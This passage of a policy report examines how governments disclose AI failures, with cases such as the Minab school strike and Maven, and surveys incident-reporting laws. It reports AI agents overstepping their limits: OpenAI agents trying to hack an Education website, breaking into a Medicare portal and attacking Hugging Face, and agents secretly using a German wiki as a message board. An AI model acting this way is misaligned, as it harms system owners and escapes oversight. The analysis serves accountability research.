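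Washington's first official statements about the strike either gave no account of it or gave a false one. On 7 March President Trump told reporters, "It was done by Iran." The next day Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said in a television interview that the Pentagon was still investigating. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked whether AI had played a role, Hegseth's office referred the question to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Central Command declined to comment because of the investigation.

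Officials leaked the preliminary finding within two weeks of the strike. According to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report*, two of them said the United States had carried it out. One called it a "targeting error" and said the military had mistaken the school for part of the base. Strong public evidence also pointed to the United States. A video showed a cruise missile hitting the base next to the school, and the research group Bellingcat identified it as a Tomahawk, which only the United States was using in the war. On 11 March Michigan Public (2026) carried an NPR report that the military had opened a formal investigation, which officials expected to take months.

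The investigation has apparently been nearly finished for a long time. Pentagon officials said they had given it to a general from outside Central Command, which carried out the strike. Members of Congress say that he submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held on to it ever since, according to Egypt Independent. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said on 19 May that the inquiry was "coming to an end".

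In late June Trump said he hadn't read the report and added, "I don't think it was us." Hegseth said the Pentagon would release it "when the appropriate time is right". The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a July CNN report that the military had also delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike.

Outside pressure has not worked so far. On 13 July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release findings from the investigation of the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the armed services and intelligence committees, told AP that Congress hadn't received enough information. In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that there were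 reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

On 13 October Jason Crow, a Democratic congressman, asked Hegseth to give a publication date by 26 October. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November, 271 days after the strike, O'Connor (2026) wrote in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

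The Pentagon reportedly received the first version of the findings more than seven months ago and has not released them. A source told CNN that officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened. A few months of silence is defensible while investigators interview witnesses, but if these accounts are right, this delay is concealment. It is unclear whether the president knowingly said something false, because nobody has shown what his staff had told him by 7 March.

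### Did AI contribute to the strike?

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. They planned many of these strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite pictures, radar, intercepted messages and other data. The software can list possible targets, rank them and suggest weapons. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

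Nearly every account agrees that the military's information on the school was out of date. A fence had separated the school from the base by 2016. An official told AP that an analyst had identified the building as a school as much as seven years before the strike, but that the people who prepared targets never learned of it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's account that the Pentagon's targeting software carried warnings to re-check old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". According to the same account, a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but its findings didn't reach the main database. The Decoder notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs that database, was behind schedule in replacing it.

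There are other reasons, besides this old data, to think humans were responsible. Former military officials told Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that the base would have been on a list that analysts had built over decades and military lawyers had examined. They said the military mostly used AI to find moving or unknown targets, not fixed ones like this. Reviewers should also have checked the site again in the day or two before the strike. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, because a simple internet search turned up the school.

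Later reporting attributes a larger role to AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation whose sources had taken part in the internal review. They said military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then included it in its recommended targets for the first day. They also said some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

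Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, calls AI's role unclear. He cites a preliminary assessment that someone had added the school to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. He also cites officials who told The New York Times that the cause was probably "human error" and not new technology.

These accounts can all be true, because a wrong label in a database could pass through Maven to an officer who had stopped checking. The disagreement is about what would have happened without Maven. If the school was already on the old list, the military might well have hit it anyway. If Maven's recommendation persuaded staff to skip a check they would otherwise have made, reliance on AI contributed to the deaths, and the strike counts as an AI failure under the definition used here.

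The American military could plausibly have re-checked its targets despite the speed of the campaign. If a proper re-check takes an analyst an hour (an invented figure), 125 analysts could have re-checked 1,000 targets in one eight-hour day, which is a lot of people but not an impossible number for the military. Someone decided how many people to assign. AP's sources say that Hegseth had cut the office that worked on preventing civilian deaths. The cuts, which had nothing to do with AI, stopped the office from updating the lists of schools, hospitals and mosques that the military should not strike, according to the same sources.

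The sources may also have their own reasons to prefer one explanation. Officials who championed Maven would rather people blamed the database, while those who lost their jobs in civilian protection would rather they blamed the cuts. Most of the sources spoke anonymously, so readers can't judge which interests may have shaped their accounts.

There is strong evidence that old data caused the original mistake, and fairly good but second-hand evidence that Maven passed it on. Nobody outside the inquiry knows whether that changed the outcome. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was that no one would check the result afterwards, because without that check a military can't tell whether its tools make things better or worse. Any such check would most likely be in the unpublished report.

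### Why a week in one case and nine months in the other?

In the nuclear accidents, governments usually admitted what outsiders could detect. The US government did not do so after Minab, even though Iranian rescuers, satellites and a video of the missile made American responsibility fairly clear within two weeks. Outsiders could see what had hit the school but not why, just as the people of Goldsboro could see a wrecked bomber but not the state of its bombs' safety switches. Silence can therefore still protect the officials who ignored the warnings, cut the staff or trusted the software.

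Journalists' access to the site and the victims' families also mattered. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, and the Pentagon first defended it. Journalists could visit the house and talk to the family, and the Pentagon accepted responsibility after 19 days. In Minab, reporters couldn't get to the site, and families feared punishment for speaking to foreign media. Iran's use of the dead children in propaganda also made it easier for Americans to dismiss true claims.

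The obvious difference between AISI's case and Minab is that nobody died in AISI's. Deaths increase the blame, and after the UN report an official admission could become evidence in a war crimes case. But deaths alone don't prevent a quick admission. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and Washington admitted it the same day. (It took years to admit that the ship had been in Iranian waters at the time.)

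The Pentagon has a better argument for withholding information because Iran could learn from a full report how the United States chooses targets, and the fighting was still going on in November. This would justify removing technical details, but not refusing to say whose missile it was. AISI's critics would presumably have accepted similar cuts if its account had exposed a weakness in GitHub. The reported plan to wait for the midterms suggests that politics also played a part, although the Pentagon didn't publish right after them either.

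Disclosure was much easier for AISI because its job is to find dangerous behaviour in AI. The incident was embarrassing, but it was also a finding, and publishing it helped other testers. The Pentagon's closest equivalent was the civilian protection office, whose staff had professional reasons to want the lessons known, but Hegseth had already reduced it. Intelligence officials had another reason for caution, because the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency had lost his job after press coverage of an analysis that undercut Trump's claims about how effective earlier strikes had been.

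AISI could also share the blame with Anthropic and OpenAI, which had made the models. Other companies had recently had similar trouble. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) describes how OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. AISI made its announcement two weeks later, and disclosing a failure is more comfortable when others have already done so.

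In principle the Pentagon could blame Palantir in the same way, but blaming a supplier helps leaders only if they haven't staked their own reputations on its product. Hegseth had promised an "AI-first" military in January, and Cooper had praised the AI tools in March. If they now blamed Maven, people would ask why they had relied on it so heavily. Blaming the database would instead raise questions about the ignored warnings.

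Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. President Trump's early statement may have been the biggest obstacle to disclosure in the American case. He blamed Iran a week after the strike and was still denying American responsibility in June, so anyone in Washington who releases a finding that the United States hit the school has to contradict him. In the British case, no minister had committed the government to a version of events before AISI published.

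## Do the nuclear and software lessons carry over to AI?

In the nuclear cases, governments usually admitted within days what outsiders could detect. With software flaws, an agency could warn the maker privately and wait for a patch. AI fits neither pattern neatly, because many AI failures leave no evidence outside the agency's computers, and some have no patch.

### What trace does a failure leave?

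Radiation is hard to contain and easy to measure. Fallout from Chernobyl set off a Swedish alarm about 56 hours after the explosion. Contamination from Kyshtym was still in the lakes and soil almost twenty years later, when Medvedev went through the Soviet research papers.

A wrong benefit decision leaves a letter to one claimant and a few lines in a log. The claimant can show people the letter, but the AI system's part in the decision usually appears only in the agency's log. The agency can delete that log once its retention period ends, whereas it couldn't delete radioactive contamination from a lake. This control over the evidence makes disclosure less likely because it lowers *p*, the chance of outside detection in the earlier model.

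In August 2025, security sensors at CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, flagged uploads of sensitive contracting documents to ChatGPT, reportedly by the agency's acting head. A Politico story reproduced in the AI Incident Database relies on four anonymous officials and says it isn't clear what an internal review concluded. None of the files was classified, and CISA said its head had permission to use ChatGPT. The public learned of the alleged leak because insiders talked. Although it wasn't a malfunction, the evidence was in internal records, as it would be for most AI failures.

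AI agents that act on other people's computers leave more evidence.

### OpenAI's agents on government websites

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used American government websites in unexpected ways. Although the agents were not a government's, the case shows how outsiders can find out what an AI system did.

The best-documented episode happened on 17 June, when agents made more than 200,000 requests to a Department of Education website that publishes civil rights statistics. They also made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack it. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, found the evidence in Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that the agents had used to fetch pages. The archive was not built to monitor AI, just as Sweden's air samplers were not built to monitor power stations.

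More than 10,000 of the requests had a tag that began with "oai", and nearly all of those sought the same school statistics, which answer a question in a public test of web research. This points to OpenAI, but an agent's owner isn't always this easy to identify. Cable and colleagues found similar attempts on Library and Archives Canada but didn't confidently attribute them to OpenAI. As with the ruthenium cloud of 2017, outsiders could prove that something had happened without proving who was responsible.

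The Department of Education heard about the hacking attempt 100 days later, on 25 September, from Transluce, the AI research lab that published these findings. OpenAI made its own announcement the same day. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026), the company's internal review found that its agents accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites, as well as Census Bureau data. The review found no sign that they had used SEC credentials, seen non-public information or changed any SEC data. OpenAI said it was notifying organisations when it identified a possible effect on their systems.

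An Education Department spokesperson said the department's own reviews had found "no evidence of any impact" on its website or databases. ABC News quotes no response from the SEC or the Census Bureau. There is no public sign that any of these agencies noticed the agents before being told. However, former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might accidentally intrude on government systems, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*.

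When a government's own AI agent fails, disclosure is more likely if people outside the government have records of what the agent did. For example, if a defence ministry's agent strays onto other people's websites, the owners may have records that the ministry can't delete.

### Was it the AI?

A government can often claim that a failure had nothing to do with AI, because a bad decision may come from the model, old data, an official who didn't check, or all three. After the Minab strike, anonymous sources blamed each of these. A government can't make the same claim about nuclear power when a reactor burns, even if people argue for years about whether the operators or the design were to blame, as they did after Chernobyl.

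The problem remains even with good statistics. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 4% of valid claims, and the rate rises to 5% after they start using an AI tool. If nothing else has changed and the tool prevents no other mistakes, it causes one in five wrongful refusals, or 1,000 among 100,000 valid claims. But nobody can tell which 1,000 people were refused because of the tool. The agency can tell any of the 5,000 wrongly refused claimants that the refusal would probably have happened anyway, since 80% of them would have been refused without the tool.

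Epidemiologists face the same difficulty with cancers after a nuclear accident. They can estimate the number of extra cases but usually can't tell which patients would otherwise have been healthy. However, they can compare the affected area with places the fallout missed. An outsider making a similar comparison for the AI tool would need the agency's error rate from before it adopted the tool, which many agencies may never have measured.

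An agency that has lost track of its AI systems may not know when one fails. In 2023 GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the AI inventories of 20 civilian agencies and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them.

Uncertainty about what caused a failure makes disclosure less likely overall. It encourages disclosure in one way, because an agency that can share the blame with a supplier has less to fear from admitting the failure. But to share the blame, the agency must first say that AI was involved, and staying silent will often look easier.

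### Can anyone fix it?

Microsoft fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue by rewriting particular lines of Windows code. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and usually nobody can identify which ones to change. The developer can retrain the model or filter its inputs and outputs, but an attacker may find a different wording that still works. Switching suppliers may not help, since AISI's researchers saw similar behaviour in several companies' models when they re-created the July hacking incident.

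Agencies following the VEP are supposed to consider whether users would install a patch. If no patch exists, a detailed report could help attackers for as long as anyone uses the model, which increases the security loss *S*. Other users of the model also remain exposed for longer, which increases *R*, the further harm from silence. In the earlier example, the larger security loss raised the threshold for disclosure to 0.73, but if *R* also rises from 1 to 7.6, the threshold falls back to 0.56. Agencies therefore have a strong reason to withhold the details of a weakness that nobody can repair, but that reason does little to justify concealing the weakness altogether.

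A failure report can often warn people without giving attackers instructions. A hospital could act on a report that a model invents test results under some conditions, even if the report omitted the exact prompts. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out OpenAI's voluntary policy for disclosing its models' misbehaviour. OpenAI published it along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

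AI can also be easier to repair than ordinary software. A supplier that hosts a model can change or withdraw it for every customer at once, whereas many organisations still hadn't installed Microsoft's patch two months after its release. But nobody can recall a model whose weights anyone can download. An agency can also stop using a system or stop acting on its output. The Australian government ended Robodebt's reliance on averaging without needing a better algorithm.

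When a flaw leaves a model open to attack, the difficulty of repairing it makes governments less likely to disclose it fully in public and makes confidential disclosure more attractive. The difficulty of repair matters much less for ordinary mistakes, such as a fraud model flagging the wrong people, because there is usually no attacker.

### Suppliers as witnesses

Each nuclear operator had its own plant, and the people who knew about a fault mostly worked there. In contrast, many agencies and private firms can use the same commercial AI model, so if it has a fault, another agency or a private firm may find it. OpenAI says more than a million government employees already have access to ChatGPT, and that an expanded agreement extends eligibility across an American public workforce of about 23 million.

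Suppose 50 organisations use the same model, and each has an independent 5% chance of finding and publishing a particular fault within a year. The chance that at least one does so is 92%. With a 1% chance each, it is still about 40%. These figures are invented, and the chances won't be independent if the organisations use the model for similar work. The calculation also covers only disclosure of the model's fault, not of the harm it caused at each organisation. A bank that publishes the fault won't know that a welfare office relied on the same model and cut off 300 families.

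The supplier may know more. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to a Chinese company doing propaganda work for provincial governments. OpenAI could see the users' prompts and a report they had uploaded on avoiding detection. The contractor was breaking OpenAI's rules, so OpenAI had good reason to expose it. OpenAI would probably be slower to expose a ministry that was a paying customer.

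Suppliers sometimes publish accounts of failures in a government body's work. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported on their models' part in the incidents during AISI's hacking tests. AISI was open about what happened anyway, but a less candid body would have had to consider what its suppliers might publish.

The Australian government had to consider this in September 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, ran Robodebt when the agency had a different name. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament.

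| Date (2026) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into the portal and retrieves some non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the intrusion |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
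| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public |

Services Australia apparently didn't know about the intrusion for 83 days. The public learned of it within about five days of the prime minister's office finding out. In the messages, officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

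This fits the earlier model, but the announcement was also easy to make because most of the blame fell on an American company. It doesn't show what the government would have done if the agent had been its own.

OpenAI didn't report the incident especially well either. It waited at least 29 days to tell Services Australia, and then used a public inbox. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised and said it should have handled its response better. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that developers have "the greatest visibility" of how their models behave, but that OpenAI's disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method. It also found that the government's own procedures were suited to attacks by malicious hackers and weren't designed to recognise an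 incident like this one.

Sometimes a supplier doesn't notice a failure, or doesn't mention it. People familiar with the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agent's part only after someone had notified the FBI (relayed in Axios, *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026). According to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026), OpenAI's agents also used a German wiki as a message board, and the company kept quiet about it for weeks.

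Evidence held by a company can be as hard to get as evidence held by a government. In a letter on 2 September, Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman, complained that OpenAI hadn't released the logs he had asked for in August (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The US Freedom of Information Act doesn't help, because it covers agencies' records and not a company's own.

Shared suppliers therefore make disclosure more likely, but mostly where the supplier hosts the model and has some reason to speak.

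### What can a supplier see on a classified network?

A supplier usually sees much less when an agency runs the model on its own network. The Department of Homeland Security's internal chatbot, DHSChat, keeps what employees type from leaving federal networks, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. Classified networks are stricter. In 2024 Microsoft set up GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies on a network with no connection to the internet.

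On a network like that, the supplier knows how it trained the model, how the model performed in tests and which version it delivered. It normally can't see what officers ask, what the model answers or what anyone does as a result. Some of its engineers may have security clearances and help on site, but they could go to prison for repeating what they see. Contracts vary, and an agency could agree to send back error reports with the secrets removed.

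A supplier can still learn about a fault from its other customers. If a bank finds that a model treats outdated records as current, the supplier can reproduce the problem and warn everyone who has the same version, including the military. It would then know that the military's copy probably has the fault, but not whether the fault had ever affected a strike. If the military has retrained its copy, the supplier can't even be confident that the fault is there. Suppliers therefore add least to outside detection in the agencies that are already the hardest to investigate.

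### Do many victims make a failure hard to hide?

AI failures may be easier to expose than nuclear ones because a single system can make decisions about hundreds of thousands of people, any of whom might complain, hire a lawyer or call a journalist. But harm spread so thinly may also go unnoticed, because each person sees one odd decision and assumes it was a one-off.

The disagreement is about how likely each victim is to expose the failure. Robodebt affected about 433,000 people. If each had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one would do so is about 99%. If each had a 1 in 10 million chance, it would be only about 4%. These probabilities are invented, but they show that a failure with many victims can still stay hidden when hardly any of them can tell what went wrong.

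Robodebt's victims could check the calculations themselves, unlike claimants whom Britain's fraud model wrongly flagged. The Medicare intrusion was even harder to notice, because nobody's payments changed. Agencies can be slow to report even familiar kinds of harm, and Information Age's *Govt agencies taking three months to report data breaches* (2026) describes such delays in Australia.

The pessimists have the better argument about systems that rank, flag or recommend, which probably make up most of the AI that governments use on the public. The optimists are right about errors that people can check for themselves, though governments don't always admit those errors once they are exposed. The Australian government, for example, defended Robodebt for almost three years after the complaints became loud.

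It also helps if the victims can find each other. The Dutch childcare affair began to come out through the roughly 300 families who had used the same childcare agency. Many shared a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, who could compare their files and see that the tax service had treated them all the same way.

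## Do current AI incident rules apply to governments?

A law requiring the Dutch tax service to report its own failures could have exposed the childcare benefits affair sooner. Several governments now have rules on reporting AI incidents, but most of these rules bind the companies that develop AI. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which covers many public bodies but not their military or national security work. Most of its duties on public bodies have not yet taken effect.

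### Public bodies under the EU AI Act

The Act's main duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI that helps decide who gets public benefits and some AI for police work and border control. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system. Both definitions explicitly include public authorities, so a ministry that commissions its own fraud model is usually a provider, and one that buys a finished product is a deployer.

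Providers must report a "serious incident" to a national regulator called a market surveillance authority. They have at most 15 days from when they or the deployer become aware of it, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, which carries the law as amended to July 2026. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might obscure the cause, which limits an agency's control over the evidence.

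The regulator passes the report to the Commission. Nothing in Article 73 requires anyone to tell the public or the people harmed.

A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

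The last of these probably matters most for welfare agencies, because it would cover a benefits model that discriminates unlawfully. If the Act had applied to the Dutch childcare model, the tax service would have had to report it once it realised that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory. But Sandra Palmen's 2017 memo wouldn't have triggered a report, because officials had cut off the families in the memo without using the model. Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act because it was simple automation. A police officer who asks Copilot about football fans is probably not using a high-risk system.

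Near misses don't count, so a European equivalent of AISI's July test would have produced no serious incident to report.

The provider is also the first to judge whether its system caused the harm. It must report once it has established a link between the two, or a reasonable likelihood of one. As in the earlier example of wrongful refusals, an agency could often say that its AI tool probably hadn't caused the mistake in a given case. The Act doesn't give the regulator an easy way to find out when an agency has decided not to report.

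Deployers have a separate reporting duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the regulator. Telling the provider first makes sense because the provider can warn its other customers. Police forces don't have to hand over "sensitive operational data". Only the data is exempt, so a force should still report that something went wrong, but the regulator may struggle to understand the report without the operational details.

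Article 26 also requires deployers to keep any system logs they control for at least six months. The delays in the welfare cases were much longer, so an agency that kept logs for only the minimum period could have deleted the relevant ones long before anyone admitted a failure.

Other parts of the Act make outside detection somewhat easier. Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, although police uses follow separate rules. Public authorities must also register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database. But entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go in a secure section that the public can't see, according to the European Commission's *Article 49* page.

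A public body that breaks the rules may not face a fine, because the EU AI Act lets each member state decide how far fines apply to its own authorities.

### The military and national security exclusion

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses them. A contractor running a targeting system for a European army is therefore exempt, like the army itself. If a European air force had carried out the Minab strike, then regardless of the number of deaths, the Act would not have required a report about the targeting software.

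The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If an army uses a face-recognition system to guard a base and the police use the same system at football matches, the police use is still covered. Cases are harder when one body does both kinds of work. A counter-terrorism unit might describe the same watch list as national security when it looks for spies and as ordinary policing when it looks for a robber. National security and public security are difficult to separate in practice, according to a Verfassungsblog commentary on the exclusion. The body that would have to report is likely to decide initially which category applies, and it has an obvious reason to choose national security.

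The Act also exempts research and testing on AI systems before they reach the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. This exemption could cover a civilian ministry's laboratory, while a defence laboratory would usually be exempt anyway.

### When do the European duties start?

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules in July 2026, on the grounds that technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. Deployers' duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

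Systems already in use before those dates have to comply only if someone significantly changes their design. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A ministry that installs a fraud model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change it could therefore avoid the new duties for more than two and a half years.

The starting date for providers is less clear. Article 73 is in a part of the Act that the amendment didn't postpone, so it formally took effect on 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists it as applicable from that date to AI in certain regulated products. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the article that defines those systems. A cautious provider would start reporting now, but an agency reluctant to report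 could argue that it doesn't yet have a high-risk system.

Official guidance hasn't settled whether these rules apply to governments. The EU AI Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, and the Commission published a draft for consultation that September (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). The Commission wrote the draft for the old timetable.

The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, describes the template for these reports. This duty doesn't apply to a ministry that only uses one of these models.

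### American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to report "critical safety incidents". These laws do not require a government agency that uses such a model to report anything.

Even the developers rarely have to report incidents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the three laws define a critical safety incident identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

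Arnold and Llerena doubt that this fourth category covers the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The AISI incident fits even less well, because the agent deceived a software project's maintainer, not the model's developer.

The Minab strike killed far more than 50 people, but California's law would probably not have required Anthropic to report it, whatever part Claude played. The law's definition of catastrophic risk mainly covers models that help make weapons of mass destruction, act without meaningful human oversight or evade control, and people approved this strike. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity. The strike's lawfulness is disputed, but a software company is not well placed to settle that and would have little wish to try in a report to a state agency.

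Developers in California send their reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's deadline is 72 hours. As Arnold and Llerena point out, a report needs little more than the date and a short summary, so a developer could comply fully without revealing how an agency had been using its model.

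### Federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) set the current rules for agencies' own use of AI in memo M-25-21. OMB asks agencies to identify "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. If a system doesn't meet the requirements, they are supposed to stop using it unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

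These are sensible precautions, and monitoring should uncover some failures. But the memo doesn't require agencies to report those failures to the public or an independent office. An agency that discovered its model had wrongly refused 5,000 people could fix the model, announce nothing and still comply with the memo. Some of those people would learn of the error if they appealed.

Agencies also publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. These describe what each system is for, but agencies don't have to list what went wrong with it. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish their individual uses. Journalists can at least use the other agencies' inventories, if they are accurate, to learn which systems to ask about.

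M-25-21 doesn't apply to AI in national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or military command. The Biden administration wrote a separate framework for these systems in October 2024. It required agencies to give executive branch officials, but not the public, a yearly list of their high-impact uses.

An AI failure might still be reportable for another reason. If an intruder steals personal data through an agency's chatbot, the 2014 information security law may require the agency to notify Congress. That law wouldn't cover a chatbot that gives thousands of veterans wrong advice about their pensions, because nobody has breached its security.

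### The Pentagon proposals

In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed an AI incident programme for the Defense Department in H.R. 8800, the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) notes that no federal programme comprehensively monitors AI incidents.

The proposal defines an incident more broadly than the European definition does. It covers cases where an AI system causes unintended harm or foreseeably could, operates outside approved guardrails, or materially degrades in performance. Near misses would count, and AISI's July incident would easily qualify. The Minab strike could also qualify if reliance on Maven contributed to it, but someone would first have to accept that Maven caused the harm. The programme would also collect reports of exploitable weaknesses that had not yet led to an incident.

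Members of the armed forces, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could all report, but it is unclear whether anyone would have to. The draft protects people who report in good faith, but its protection for contractors is limited. It rules out adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone", so the department could presumably still cancel a contract because of the fault the report described. That might make a company with a $200 million contract hesitate to report.

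The defence secretary would appoint an official to receive the reports. Wiley's account mentions sharing the lessons learned, but no recipient outside the department. Reports that stayed inside the department wouldn't count as disclosure, but they could still prevent accidents, and they would create records that an inspector or a congressional committee could request later. After Minab, though, the problem was apparently that information didn't leave the Pentagon.

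The programme's future depended on negotiations in Congress. By July the House and the Senate had separate versions of the defence bill. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares them.

*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October 2026 bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. The bill would require Pentagon contractors with AI deals worth $100 million or more to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. They would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour in a model once they knew it was serious. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

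This would help the Pentagon decide which models to trust. Suppliers usually can't see how officers use a model on a classified network, though. The Pentagon can, but the duties Vincent describes all fall on the suppliers.

### Britain and China

British government departments publish descriptions of their algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Government policy, not law, requires central departments and some public bodies that deliver services to people to follow it. The standard covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them. Departments can leave out tools used for national security and details they could withhold from a freedom-of-information request.

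A record explains what a tool does, what data it uses and what its known risks are. The standard doesn't require a department to add an entry when the tool fails. It wouldn't have helped in Birmingham either, because local police forces take part voluntarily and nobody had approved the use of Copilot.

In November 2026 a minister said that there was no central record of the AI models in use across government. Without one, it is harder to act on other people's disclosures. When AISI's researchers reported in October that several companies' models misbehaved in similar ways, nobody could look up which departments were using those models, so each department would have had to hear the news and check for itself.

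In China, the main rules on generative AI bind those who offer services to the public, so a ministry's internal use is generally outside them. The country's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, do cover state bodies. Central government bodies must report an incident to their own cybersecurity office within two hours, and if the incident is major, that office has another hour to tell the national regulator. Incidents can result from software defects as well as attacks, so some AI failures should qualify, at least where they damage a network or its data, but a biased benefits model probably wouldn't.

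These deadlines are much shorter than any in the EU Act, but the reports go up to higher levels of the state. Central organs send even their first report to a part of the same body. Under the Chinese rules, leaders in Beijing may learn more about what has gone wrong while the public learns no more than before.

### The rules compared

The table treats a rule as covering public bodies if an ordinary agency using AI would have a duty under it.

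| Rule | Duty-holder | Public bodies covered? | Military and security uses excluded? | Recipient | Deadline | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI | Yes, if they build or commission it | Yes, if the use is exclusively of that kind | National regulator | 15 days (10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure) | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (from December 2027) | Deployers of high-risk AI | Yes, with an exemption for sensitive police data | Yes, as above | Provider, then regulator | Immediately | Not required |
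| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | No | Users have no duty | State emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Anonymised yearly summary |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No | Users have no duty | State office | 72 hours | Yearly report |
| US memo M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Yes, but no incident reports | Yes | OMB and the public, for inventories | Yearly | Uses, not failures |
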